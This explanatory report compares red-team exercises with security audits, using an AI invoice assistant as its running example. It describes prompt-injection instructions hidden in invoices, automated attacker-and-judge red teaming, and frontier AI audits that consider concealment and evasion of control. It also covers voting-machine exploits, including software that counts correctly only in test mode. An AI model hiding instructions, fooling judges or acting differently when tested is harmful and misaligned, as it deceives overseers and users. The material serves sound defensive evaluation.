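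This stage produces a list of attacks to try, in order, with the reasons for choosing them. Under the ECB's guidance on test plans in *TIBER-EU* (2025), the red team drafts this document at the start of the testing phase.

### Carrying out the attacks

The testers then run the planned attacks and log what they did, when they did it and how the system responded. They should log failed attacks too. If they record only the invoice that fooled the assistant, the firm cannot tell whether it was the second attempt or the two-hundredth.

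An exercise can also go wrong at this stage if the testers do not stay in their role. A tester who knows from the developers where the supplier list is stored may be tempted to edit it, which the dishonest supplier could not do. The finding may still be useful, but it does not show what the dishonest supplier could achieve. Robbins and colleagues therefore advise checking that an operational red team stays within its constraints.

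### Using AI models to attack and judge

Two people can write only a limited number of test invoices in three weeks. Automated red teaming can test more by using an attacker model, a target (here, the assistant) and a judge. The attacker model writes an invoice intended to produce a false payment, the assistant processes it, and the judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacker model uses the result to reword the invoice and tries again, until an attack succeeds or it reaches a set limit.

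At the end, the team can calculate an attack success rate. This number depends on the judge as well as the target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the effect. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it correctly marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. On average, the reported rate is then:

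reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When real successes are rare, false positives can make up most of the reported success rate. Suppose 2% of attacks on the assistant succeed, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the failed attacks. The reported rate will be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.116, nearly six times the true rate.

Judge errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones, so the reported rate is 60%. A buyer comparing these rates would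 wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the system with a reported rate of 0.60, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. The correction works only if the judge is clearly better than guessing. A judge that guesses has equal true and false positive rates, so the formula divides by zero, and the judge's reported rate contains no information about the target.

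Some judges may be little better than chance at recognising harmful outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four established judges with researchers and hired labellers, who rated 6,642 outputs that five kinds of attack had drawn from four AI models. On a set that was half harmful and half harmless, the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Combining them did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

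This result overstates how bad the judges are in ordinary use. The labellers saw only outputs that another judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The sample also cannot show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed. The evidence that judges inflate success rates is stronger. By the paper's counts, the labellers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs as harmful, or about 22%. They were not especially strict, since they counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

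Some attacks benefit more than others from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and selects the output a judge rates as most harmful. With so many attempts, it is likely to find an output that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest after correction for false positives. Attacks that use the judge's score to improve their next attempt carry a similar risk, because they may get better at fooling the judge without getting better at defeating the target.

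Judge errors alone are less likely to explain a large difference between models. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 requests for help with computer crime to six models. An AI judge found violations in 44% of the replies from one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and in less than 1% of those from each of the two best closed models. The judge would have to treat the models very differently to produce this gap by mistake. Judge errors could much more easily explain a difference between 12% and 15%.

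The building-supplies firm can avoid most of these problems because a false payment leaves a record in the dummy bank account. An ordinary program can check for that record, so the firm needs an AI judge only for vaguer harms, such as a rude or misleading reply to a supplier.

### Report, repair and retest

The testers turn their log into findings, each with evidence, a severity rating and the steps needed to reproduce it. The ECB's tests describe the bank's strengths and weaknesses instead of giving a pass or fail result. This seems sensible, because a bank that feared failing would have a reason to ask for an easy test. If a report lists 60 findings in no particular order, the firm may fix the easiest ones first instead of the most serious. A leaked report is dangerous because it contains instructions for attacking the firm.

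The firm then decides what to repair and what remaining (residual) risk to accept. It helps if the attackers and defenders review the results together, which is called purple teaming. In the ECB's *TIBER-EU* purple-teaming guidance (2025), the two teams jointly identify weaknesses in protection and detection, which then go into the repair plan.

A common mistake is to fix the testers' example without fixing the underlying weakness. If the developers block only the exact sentence that the testers hid in the invoice, a slightly different sentence would still work. Removing all text invisible to a human reader would be better, but an attacker could still write the instruction in visible text. Comparing every payment with the delivery records would help whether the instruction was hidden or visible.

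In the retest, the team repeats the attacks on the repaired system. Robbins and colleagues suggest keeping the attack plans and tools so that the owner can repeat the attacks after a repair and on later versions. This stage is easy to skip because the testers' contract may end before the developers finish the repairs.

One replay is not enough to confirm a repair to an AI system. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* warns that attack success rates may not be reproducible across sessions. If the hidden instruction worked one time in ten before the repair, ten replays would have a 35% chance of all failing even if the developers had changed nothing. It takes 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%. The testers should also try new wordings, since replaying the old attack tests only that attack.

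### What happens to the findings

A red team can do all this well and still change nothing. The Defense Science Board's chairman described the Pentagon's record with red teams as "mixed at best", and the board listed typical causes of failure. Some teams do not take the assignment seriously, some lack the skill or money to challenge the blue team, and some lose decision-makers' trust by leaking their findings.

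The hardest problem is how much independence to give the team. A team that works too closely with the organisation may start to guess what its sponsor wants to hear, but one that is too far from the decisions, or has too little contact with the blue team, becomes just another outside critic. The board observed that the Pentagon could get plenty of outside criticism for free. It proposed giving red teams a senior protector and a process that guarantees their findings will be seriously considered, though not necessarily accepted.

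The Countermeasures Hands-On Program, in which young engineers built missile countermeasures from commercial parts, shows why good evidence may not be enough. It began after an earlier Defense Science Board task force, in 1992, worried that planners were neglecting relatively simple countermeasures. Working hardware in a flight test is about as strong as a red team's evidence can get, yet the board could not tell whether the programme had made much difference.

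The board thought Donald Rumsfeld's 1998 commission on missile threats had perhaps influenced the management of missile defence more than any other outside red team, although it built nothing. Congress had created the commission by law, and Rumsfeld was a former secretary of defense. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since the commission also addressed a larger political question, but they fit the board's view that senior support matters. The Air Force's red team judges its own influence by whether its data has changed a development plan or a purchase, which is a useful test.

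Problems with Millennium Challenge 2002 began during the exercise. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 personnel. The exercise combined live troops with computer simulation to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information and technology. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) puts the cost at $250 million. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, promised "free play" and said the red team could win.

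Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red team, playing the commander of an unnamed Gulf power in a scenario set in 2007. He expected the American fleet to attack, so he struck first with speedboats full of explosives and missiles from land, ships and low-flying aircraft. By Zenko's account, the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper recalled that it was over in five or ten minutes.

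Kernan had the controllers refloat the fleet. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), records that they counted only four ships as destroyed, based on the "minimal ships needed" for the blue force to continue. They also repeatedly changed the rules for night operations, and under one version blue could start a fight but red could not. Later, they forbade the red team to shoot at blue's transport aircraft and ordered it to put its air defences in the open. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise, when he found that his chief of staff was receiving orders directly from the controllers. The blue team went on to achieve most of its objectives.

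Kernan had a practical reason to refloat the ships. The live troops had interrupted their normal training and had only 36 hours for their part of the exercise, which required a fleet. Zenko argues that popular accounts rely too heavily on Van Riper's version of events. Restarting a simulation after a surprise defeat is reasonable if the organisers keep the first result and learn from it. Using the later, constrained rounds as evidence that the concept works is much harder to defend. Senior officials nevertheless announced that the exercise had validated every major concept. The command later conceded in its final report that controllers had constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted".

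Van Riper's report is more careful than his reputation might suggest. He rated some of the restrictions minor and others significant, and explained which conclusions each one affected. For example, the blue force had fired 67 more interceptor missiles of a future type than would have existed even if the first deliveries had come a year early, so he warned against drawing any conclusions from blue's success in missile defence.

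He gave six copies of the report to the command's senior leaders and, according to Zenko, never received feedback. The blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, was more receptive. He admitted that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy", and estimates that he later ordered at least 20 red teams to be created in his commands in Europe and Korea.

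## How a security audit works and how it differs

In a security audit, auditors check a system or organisation against stated criteria and judge whether it meets them. Audits are better suited than red teaming to drawing general conclusions. One contest could not have validated every major concept in Millennium Challenge 2002, even if the red team had played freely throughout.

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) is the current international guide to such audits. It distinguishes audits by who carries them out. An organisation can audit itself, a customer can audit its supplier, or an independent body can audit a company to certify it or check that it obeys the law.

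### From criteria to certificate

Suppose a large builder will buy from the building-supplies firm only if the firm holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The certificate would cover the firm's management system, meaning its policies, objectives and the processes for achieving them. It would not guarantee that the invoice assistant is free of flaws.

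The criteria are the requirements that auditors compare the evidence with. According to Schellman's *Lifecycle of the ISO 27001 Certification Process*, auditors use both the standard and the organisation's own requirements. Here the firm's own requirements include the $5,000 approval limit. The firm and the certifier also agree on a scope, which sets the places, departments, activities and period that the audit covers. If the scope includes the accounts department but not the warehouse, the certificate provides no information about the warehouse.

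Certifiers normally split the first audit into two stages. In Stage 1, according to LRQA's *Assessment process*, they assess the design of the management system, look at the firm's internal audits and plan the sampling for Stage 2. CertPro's *ISO 27001 Audit* gives typical durations for a mid-sized organisation: one or two days for Stage 1, four to eight weeks for correcting the problems found, and two to five days for Stage 2.

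Stage 2 tests whether people do what the documents require. The German certifier TÜV NORD CERT agrees on the plan with the customer beforehand and begins with a meeting to explain the procedure. At the building-supplies firm, the auditors would interview a clerk, watch her deal with an invoice and read the payment records. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of the current guide, auditors should accept information as evidence only if they can verify it to some degree. If the clerk says managers always approve large payments, the auditors should therefore give her statement little weight until the records support it.

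Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so they take samples. Suppose the firm made 5,000 payments above the limit last year, and the auditors pick 60 at random. If 5% of the payments lacked approval, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That chance falls to about 45% if 1% lacked approval, and to 1.2% if only one payment did. A sample of this size can show that people usually follow a rule, but it can easily miss a rare exception, which may be a fraudulent payment. Auditors can improve the odds by picking the riskiest payments, but then the sample no longer represents the rest.

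If two of the 60 payments lack approval, the auditors record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement, and they may grade it as minor or major. They go through the evidence with the firm to check that it is accurate, and they record any unresolved disagreement. They then weigh all the findings to reach a conclusion, which financial auditors call an opinion. At the closing meeting, they should also tell the firm about anything that lowers confidence in that conclusion, such as records they could not obtain.

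Before it gets the certificate, the firm has to respond to each nonconformity with a plan and evidence of correction, depending on the nonconformity's grade. Shorter surveillance audits follow in the next two years, and a full reassessment in the third.

Certifiers have to follow rules too. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024) covers how they determine the length of an audit, how they sample a company with many sites, and when they suspend or withdraw a certificate. These rules are meant to make audits consistent, and ISO's draft is likewise meant to help auditors who work separately reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Two red teams are much less likely to do so, because their results depend heavily on skill and on which ideas they happen to try.

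### What each result proves

A red team that gets one false invoice paid has proved that a weakness exists, at least in the copy of the assistant it attacked. A failed attack proves much less, because real attackers may succeed where the red team failed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier AI Auditing* about tests that imitate a foreign state's hackers.

How much a failure is worth depends on how likely the team was to succeed if there was something to find. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the assistant has a flaw that a dishonest supplier could use. Let d be the probability that the testers would find such a flaw. If they find nothing, the probability that the flaw exists falls to:

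p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose the firm starts at p = 0.5. If excellent testers (d = 0.9) fail to find the flaw, the probability that it exists falls to about 0.09. If the testers would find it only 40% of the time (d = 0.4), the probability falls only to about 0.38. The firm rarely knows d, and a short exercise with little access makes d small.

An audit can support a general statement because its criteria form a finite list. Auditors can check every item, if only by sampling, whereas nobody can list every possible attack. But the statement covers only those criteria. If a rule applies to payments above $5,000, ten false invoices for $4,900 comply with it, and an auditor checking that rule would find nothing wrong even though the firm lost $49,000. Auditors can also find a nonconformity that no thief could use, such as a manager approving a payment by phone and forgetting to record it.

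| | Red-team exercise | Security audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can a particular adversary reach a particular goal? | Does the organisation meet the stated criteria? |
| Coverage | A few routes to the goal, in depth | Every criterion in scope, usually by sampling |
| Knowledge given to testers | Anything from an email address to the full design, by agreement | The documents, records and staff needed to judge each criterion |
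| Warning given to defenders | Often none, although some exercises involve the builders | An agreed plan and timetable |
| Output | Attacks that worked, with evidence and proposed repairs | Findings of conformity or nonconformity, a conclusion and sometimes a certificate |
| Meaning of a pass | One team did not reach its goal with the time and access it had | The evidence showed that the organisation met the criteria, within the scope and period |

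Advance warning is a much bigger problem for a test of how staff behave under attack than for an audit. A clerk who expects a fake invoice this week will read every invoice carefully, but a firm that learns in May of an audit cannot produce a year's worth of missing approvals by June without forging them.

### The National Security Agency's three levels

Between checking policies and imitating an enemy, there is a third kind of work, a technical search for flaws. The Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), an NSA white paper in an annex to one of the board's reports, sets out three levels of service for military networks:

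- Level I is a review of an organisation's security policies, plans and procedures, to see whether a minimal level of protection is in place. Assessors need no special legal authority, and the NSA had begun to authorise contractors to do this work.
- Level II is an in-depth technical examination. Specialists look for "any and all vulnerabilities", whichever adversary might use them. The NSA's general counsel had to approve each one before anyone touched the network.
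- Level III is red teaming. The team acts as an opposing force in an exercise, sometimes without notice to the defenders, and the Secretary of Defense had to approve it.

The NSA called Level I a "vulnerability assessment", a term that now usually means the technical search done at Level II.

At the building-supplies firm, Level I assessors would read the payment policy. Level II specialists would examine the mail server, the payment software and the program that opens attachments. A Level III red team would try to get paid for goods it never delivered. Level II would probably produce the longest list of flaws, since a red team needs only one route that works. But only Level III would test whether the staff notice an attack, respond to it and recover.

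It usually makes sense to start at Level I, because using skilled attackers to find basic gaps, such as the lack of a password policy, is expensive. Red teams were also scarce. The white paper planned for only eight red-team exercises in the 2000 fiscal year, rising to 24 a year by 2004. It describes the three levels as a cycle, so after facing a red team, an organisation decides which level it needs next.

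The NSA had a stake in who did the work. It used the white paper to argue that it should lead the search for vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, and called itself the only body there able to do this type of red teaming. Its account of the three levels does not depend on that claim, but it conceded that many organisations in government and industry defined the work differently.

### When red teaming is the wrong choice

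Robbins and colleagues at Sandia list six situations in which another kind of assessment may be better. The examples here are invented.

- The operating environment is unknown, because it is new or because there are too many possible ones.
- The owner has already identified the security problems. A firm that knows its attachment program is out of date should update it before paying anyone to break in through it.
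- The risk or the consequences of an attack are negligible, as with a screen that shows the canteen menu.
- A fixed model, a test bench or a tool can do the same job. A scanner can find outdated software every night at little cost.
- Compliance testing or certification is sufficient. The builder who asked for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will not accept a report on a failed burglary instead.
- The owner is not prepared for an extreme answer.

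Certification is most likely to be enough when the threats are familiar and the criteria already cover them. This is often true of locks and payroll systems, but much less often of a new technology. For example, a standard can't require a defence against hidden text in invoices until someone has thought of that attack.

Being unprepared for an extreme answer is the most debatable reason on the list, because an owner who cannot bear to hear that a product needs a complete redesign may be the one who most needs to hear it. Still, Millennium Challenge supports Sandia's advice, because its organisers had no good way to continue after an early defeat and overrode the result. It is better to plan for such a result. The building-supplies firm could decide in advance that if a false invoice gets through on the first day, clerks will send all payments until the developers have repaired the assistant.

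### Auditing AI before the criteria are settled

Audits work best when people agree on the criteria. People agree to some extent on how a company should manage AI, but much less on how safe the resulting system should be. Certifiers can audit a company's AI management system against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks these certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), which includes rules on conflicts of interest. For example, certifiers may lecture on public courses only if they use generic, publicly available information. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

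Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious audit for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Independent auditors with access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one part can be misleading about the rest. For example, an audit might find the public chatbot well protected but miss a less restricted model that the company uses internally. Correct test results can also go out of date, for instance if the company relaxes a filter a week later. Under the proposal, a certificate would therefore lapse or drop a level automatically when an important assumption stops being true, whereas an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally relies on yearly checks.

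The proposal has four assurance levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Typical length | Use of attacks | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Limited red teaming of one system | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Extensive, targeted red teaming | Problems outside the samples, and training runs that the company hides |
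| 3, high | Several years | Less prominent than constant monitoring of models and computing power | Very sophisticated deception, and hardware that someone has tampered with |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Red teams attack the audit's own verification tools | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit about $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible. They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a market in audits, which is a reason to examine the recommendations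 closely but does not affect the definitions.

Their sample conclusions show how unsettled criteria affect what auditors can conclude. At Level 1, the auditors report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion has the same weakness as a red-team exercise that finds nothing. At Level 2, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. This is an ordinary audit conclusion based on a clear criterion, but the company set that criterion itself.

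Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no audit criteria are yet both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. They want experts to develop such criteria but warn that companies may learn to meet them instead of reducing the risk. They also regard loosely structured red teaming as essential for finding failures that a standard procedure would miss. In a young field, an attack that succeeds in red teaming can later become an audit criterion.

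### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has passed an audit requirement before there are agreed criteria for the audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which the similar laws in California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

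The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Catastrophic risks are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a biological weapon or a model that evades control.

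Each year an independent auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

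Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement, because outsiders have often been unable to tell whether a developer did what it promised. But the bill mostly lists topics that a company's framework must address and lets the company decide what to commit to. For example, the company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the bill does not set them. A developer with lenient thresholds could therefore pass while a stricter developer fails for missing one of its own. Publishing the framework partly limits this problem, because critics can read it and object.

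The audit also does not have to include an attack. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its framework require. The framework must cover how the company uses third parties, which might well be red teams, to assess catastrophic risks and the company's defences against those risks.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the audit requirement begins, to find and fix problems early. This makes sense for an audit because the company is trying to meet the criteria. But rehearsing the defenders would spoil a surprise red-team attack meant to test how they normally behave.

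### Is the difference only a matter of labels?

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that security audits and red teaming are the same activity. Auditors can commission attacks, as in the AI proposal, and ISO's draft counts a test as one source of objective evidence. Red teams can also follow checklists, and benchmarking, one of Sandia's eight types of red teaming, can measure progress towards a security specification, which is very close to an audit.

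A security audit and a red-team exercise can use the same methods, so someone who watched a tester send a fake invoice could not tell which one it was part of. They differ in how they treat a result that nobody planned for. For example, if auditors commission an attack to check the rule on approvals, a false invoice for $6,000 might go to the manager, as the rule requires, while ten for $4,900 each go through without his approval. The audit would find that the firm followed the rule. Under the draft guide, an auditor who notices a problem outside the scope should report it to the team leader, who may pass it on to the firm. A red team trying to obtain a false payment would put the ten invoices at the top of its report.

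Auditors can stop when they have enough evidence on every criterion, but a red team has no complete list to work through, so it stops when it reaches its goal or runs out of time.

The freedom the testers had therefore matters more than whether a report calls their work a red team exercise or an audit. If a "red team" sent an AI model 200 fixed prompts and could not depart from them, its work was closer to an audit with 200 criteria, and a clean result reveals little about how the model responds to other prompts. A law or contract can also make a red-team exercise one of the criteria of an audit. If that criterion requires only that the exercise took place and that the company responded to the findings, the company can pass the audit even if the red team broke in.

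## What red teams and audits each find

Researchers have a few times examined the same technology in more than one way and published the results. Some of the best records come from voting systems and medical software. Most of these cases combined an attack with a source-code review, in which specialists read the code and look for mistakes. Such a review is closer to the NSA's Level II than to a certification audit. The California and medical cases are especially useful because they also involve certification.

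### California's voting machines

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, asked the University of California to examine voting systems that the state had already certified, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007) notes that vendors had often cited the confidentiality of their code when asked for an independent review of a certified system. This time the researchers got access, and separate teams attacked each system, read its source code and reviewed its documents, including laboratory reports and data from the state's own certification tests.

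The Sequoia voting system allows a close comparison because eight people attacked it while eight others read its code. The table draws on the red team's public report, *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System* (UC Santa Barbara Computer Security Group), and the code team's report, *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007).

| | Red team | Source-code review |
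|---|---|---|
| Task | Try to alter votes, counts or election records | Judge whether the software has effective safeguards against error and abuse |
| Time | June 12 to July 10 | May 31 to July 20, with the code available from June 7 |
| Access | A full set of equipment, configured as in a real election | More than 800,000 lines of code, but very little access to the machines |
| Output | Working attacks | Four structural weaknesses, with specific examples |
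| Main limits | Too little time to test every component thoroughly | No line-by-line reading, and no check that the code matched the machines in use |

The red team built a working attack on Sequoia's touchscreen voting machine. Election staff load the ballot into it from a memory cartridge. The team prepared a cartridge that exploited a programming error during loading and replaced the machine's built-in software without any noticeable sign. Before an election, officials switch the machine to a test mode to check that it counts correctly. The team also wrote replacement software that could detect this mode, so it could count correctly during the test and falsify the count on election day. An auditor who confirmed that every machine had passed its accuracy test would have found nothing wrong.

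The attackers also found a breach of a written rule, which an auditor would normally find. The 2002 Voting Systems Standards restricted interpreters, which are programs that run new commands without the software being rebuilt, but the touchscreen machine contained a fully working one. One of its commands could change a counter that Sequoia's representatives had described as tamper-proof. The system had gone through certification with this interpreter in it.

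The code team could make much broader statements. It concluded that none of the software mechanisms for sending election results or updating software had reliable protection against tampering. Both teams noticed that the secret keys protecting the votes were stored in the machines' software. The code team added that the keys were apparently identical in all the equipment Sequoia shipped. Someone who obtained a similar machine in another state could therefore extract the keys that protected elections in every California county using the system.

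Some of the mistakes were very simple. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* describes a password encryption method that Sequoia had invented, which turned "sekret" into "sekretXYZ". (Wagner replaced the real last three letters with XYZ for security.) Anyone who read the code would see the problem at once.

Wagner, who led the code and document reviews, also describes how malicious software could spread through each of the three systems. In Diebold's case, one person with no special access could put malicious data on one memory card at a polling place. When staff upload the results on election night, the card would infect the county's central computers. Those computers would then write the malicious software onto the cards for the next election, and the cards would infect every polling-place machine in the county. A team attacking a single machine could easily miss this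 danger, because finding it requires following the data through the whole system and across two elections.

Neither team had enough time. Blaze and colleagues estimate that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines of code an hour, so reading Sequoia's code once would have taken about 8,000 hours of work, and they had the code for only six weeks. They therefore concentrated on the parts most important to security and moved on once they had found several related flaws in one place. They warn that a review like theirs is particularly unlikely to find a deliberately hidden back door, such as the Multics trap door. The red teams' results were also incomplete. Matt Bishop, who led that part of the review, called them a "lower bound" in iTnews' *Electronic voting systems vulnerable to hackers*.

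### The same flaw, rated differently

An earlier study of the Sequoia system had found some of these weaknesses. In 2006 Alameda County commissioned Pacific Design Engineering to evaluate the system. The firm noted that the touchscreen machine used constant encryption keys, which anyone with physical access could discover, and that someone could copy the contents of one results cartridge onto another. But it concluded that the system was "inherently secure" and that better procedures would deal with the remaining risks.

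One of the firm's reasons was that the touchscreen machine did not run a publicly available operating system such as Windows, so attackers could not get a copy, study it and build tools to exploit it. The Santa Barbara team tested this assumption by attacking the machine, and found that its own operating system made the attack easier to write because it arranged memory so simply.

This may be the most useful finding in the California review for anyone choosing between methods. The attack revealed little new about the encryption keys, but it overturned a judgment about how much the system's weaknesses mattered. A reviewer who finds a flaw on paper has to guess how hard it would be to exploit, and can overestimate or underestimate the difficulty.

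Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) objected to the state that the exercise was unrealistic because an election depends on people and processes as well as equipment. This is true, and Bishop (2007) states in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams made no assumptions about procedures that might have reduced the risk. For example, a rule that two poll workers must stay with each machine might well stop someone from swapping a cartridge.

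The leader of the Sequoia code review team answered part of this objection in Blaze (2007), *California voting systems code review now released*. He argued that the red teams had not cheated, because the built-in protections they faced did not work. His team also warned that many of the locks, seals and procedures seemed to have been planned for much more secure software. The red team had easily bypassed the seals on the touchscreen machines, which Sequoia's own representatives had set up. But the code team did not examine any county's procedures, and the red team set them aside, so the results do not show how often an attack would succeed in a real election.

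On August 3, 2007, Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems and reapproved them under stricter conditions, according to the California Secretary of State. Both teams' findings supported that decision. The red team showed that someone could break the systems, and the code team showed that the cause was their design rather than a few isolated mistakes. Blaze thought the manufacturers would have to re-engineer the systems from the ground up, and he was "at a loss to explain" how any of them had passed certification.

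The two Sequoia reports do not independently confirm each other, however. The code team often consulted the red team, and its leader says they collaborated closely. This was a sensible way to find flaws, but it means nobody can tell what either team would have found alone.

### Swiss Post's internet voting system

In 2019 the Swiss postal service invited the public to attack the internet voting system it had developed with the company Scytl. It had also published the source code on February 7, and people who read the code found the most serious known flaws.

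The system was supposed to let people verify an election without having to trust the authorities running it. The encrypted votes passed through a series of servers. Each server shuffled and re-encrypted the votes so that nobody could connect a vote to a voter, then produced a mathematical proof that the votes coming out matched the votes that went in. The servers also decrypted the votes and had to prove they had done so correctly.

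The shuffle proof relied on commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The server fixes a value in advance without revealing it, and should not be able to change it later. In one common type of commitment, the hidden value is m, the server chooses a random number r, and it publishes:

C = g^m × h^r

Here g and h are public numbers. Suppose somebody knows a secret number t for which h = g^t. Then C = g^(m + t × r), so any other m and r with the same total, m + t × r, produce the same C. For example, if t = 2, m = 5 and r = 3, the total is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. The person who knows t can later claim that the hidden value was 1 and the random number was 5, because 1 + 2 × 5 is also 11. Nobody can detect the change from C, which stays the same. In real systems the numbers are so large that nobody can work out t from g and h, so the remaining risk is that someone could have known t from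 the start.

In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed that the Swiss Post code used commitments with a trapdoor of this general kind. An authority that knew the secret values could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification. They published on March 12, less than five weeks after the code came out. Haines and Haenni found the same flaw independently.

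*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, then described a flaw in the decryption proofs. To prove that it has decrypted a vote correctly, a server has to answer a challenge that it could not predict. Many systems, including this one, save time by having the server calculate the challenge from the statement it is proving. This is safe only if the calculation covers the whole statement. If it leaves something out, a cheating server can calculate the challenge first and then choose the missing part to fit. A cheating decryption service could use this flaw to turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count, and the proofs would still verify.

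An intrusion test could easily miss both flaws. Its participants try to break in from outside, but the attacker in both cases is an authority that already runs part of the system. A successful attack would also look like a normal election, because the proof that was supposed to fail if something went wrong would still pass. A tester would have to know the mathematics well enough to suspect the proof itself, and the easiest way to check it would then be to read the code.

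The flaws mattered even though only an insider could use them. The proofs were meant to protect voters from dishonest insiders, so that voters would not have to trust the authorities.

The Swiss case shows that testing how well a system keeps outsiders out cannot establish that the system is safe from its own operators. It doesn't show that reading code is generally the better method. Reading the code could not show whether Swiss Post had configured its servers safely or whether its staff would notice a break-in, and an intrusion test is much better suited to those questions.

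Swiss Post stopped offering the system and began developing a new one. In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022) found that its documents were much clearer than before. The clearer documents exposed many problems that had gone unseen in earlier versions, which the reviewers counted as progress. A review may therefore find few problems either because the software is good or because the documents are too unclear to reveal them.

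### Certified medical records

The Californian and Swiss examples mostly compared attacks with code reading. Medical-records software offers a more direct comparison with an audit. A 2009 US law provided up to $34 billion in incentives for health-care providers to use certified systems. The leading certifier, CCHIT, had already certified more than 200 products, which together held over 75% of the market. From 2011, its certification was to include 46 security criteria, with 60 hands-on tests and 52 items for which the developer only had to supply documents.

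Smith, Austin and colleagues, in *Challenges for Protecting the Privacy of Health Information* (2010), spent a total of about 150 hours attacking two products. These were OpenEMR, a free system whose developers were seeking certification, and a commercial product whose makers asked to stay anonymous. For each attack that worked, the team checked whether it violated any of CCHIT's criteria and whether any of the tests would have exposed it.

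None of the tests would have caught the common flaws that the team exploited. In OpenEMR, the team logged in as a front-office worker and typed a database command where the program expected a patient number. The program returned all users' encrypted passwords, which a free website could decode. In both products, the team could also put a short script in a record to make a page go blank for everyone who opened it.

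Certification missed these two attacks for different reasons. CCHIT had a reasonable criterion requiring the system to verify that people were who they claimed to be. Stealing passwords clearly violated it, but none of the tests tried to steal them. No criterion required the system to remain available, so the blank page broke no rule. Better tests would catch the password attack, but catching the blank page would require a new criterion.

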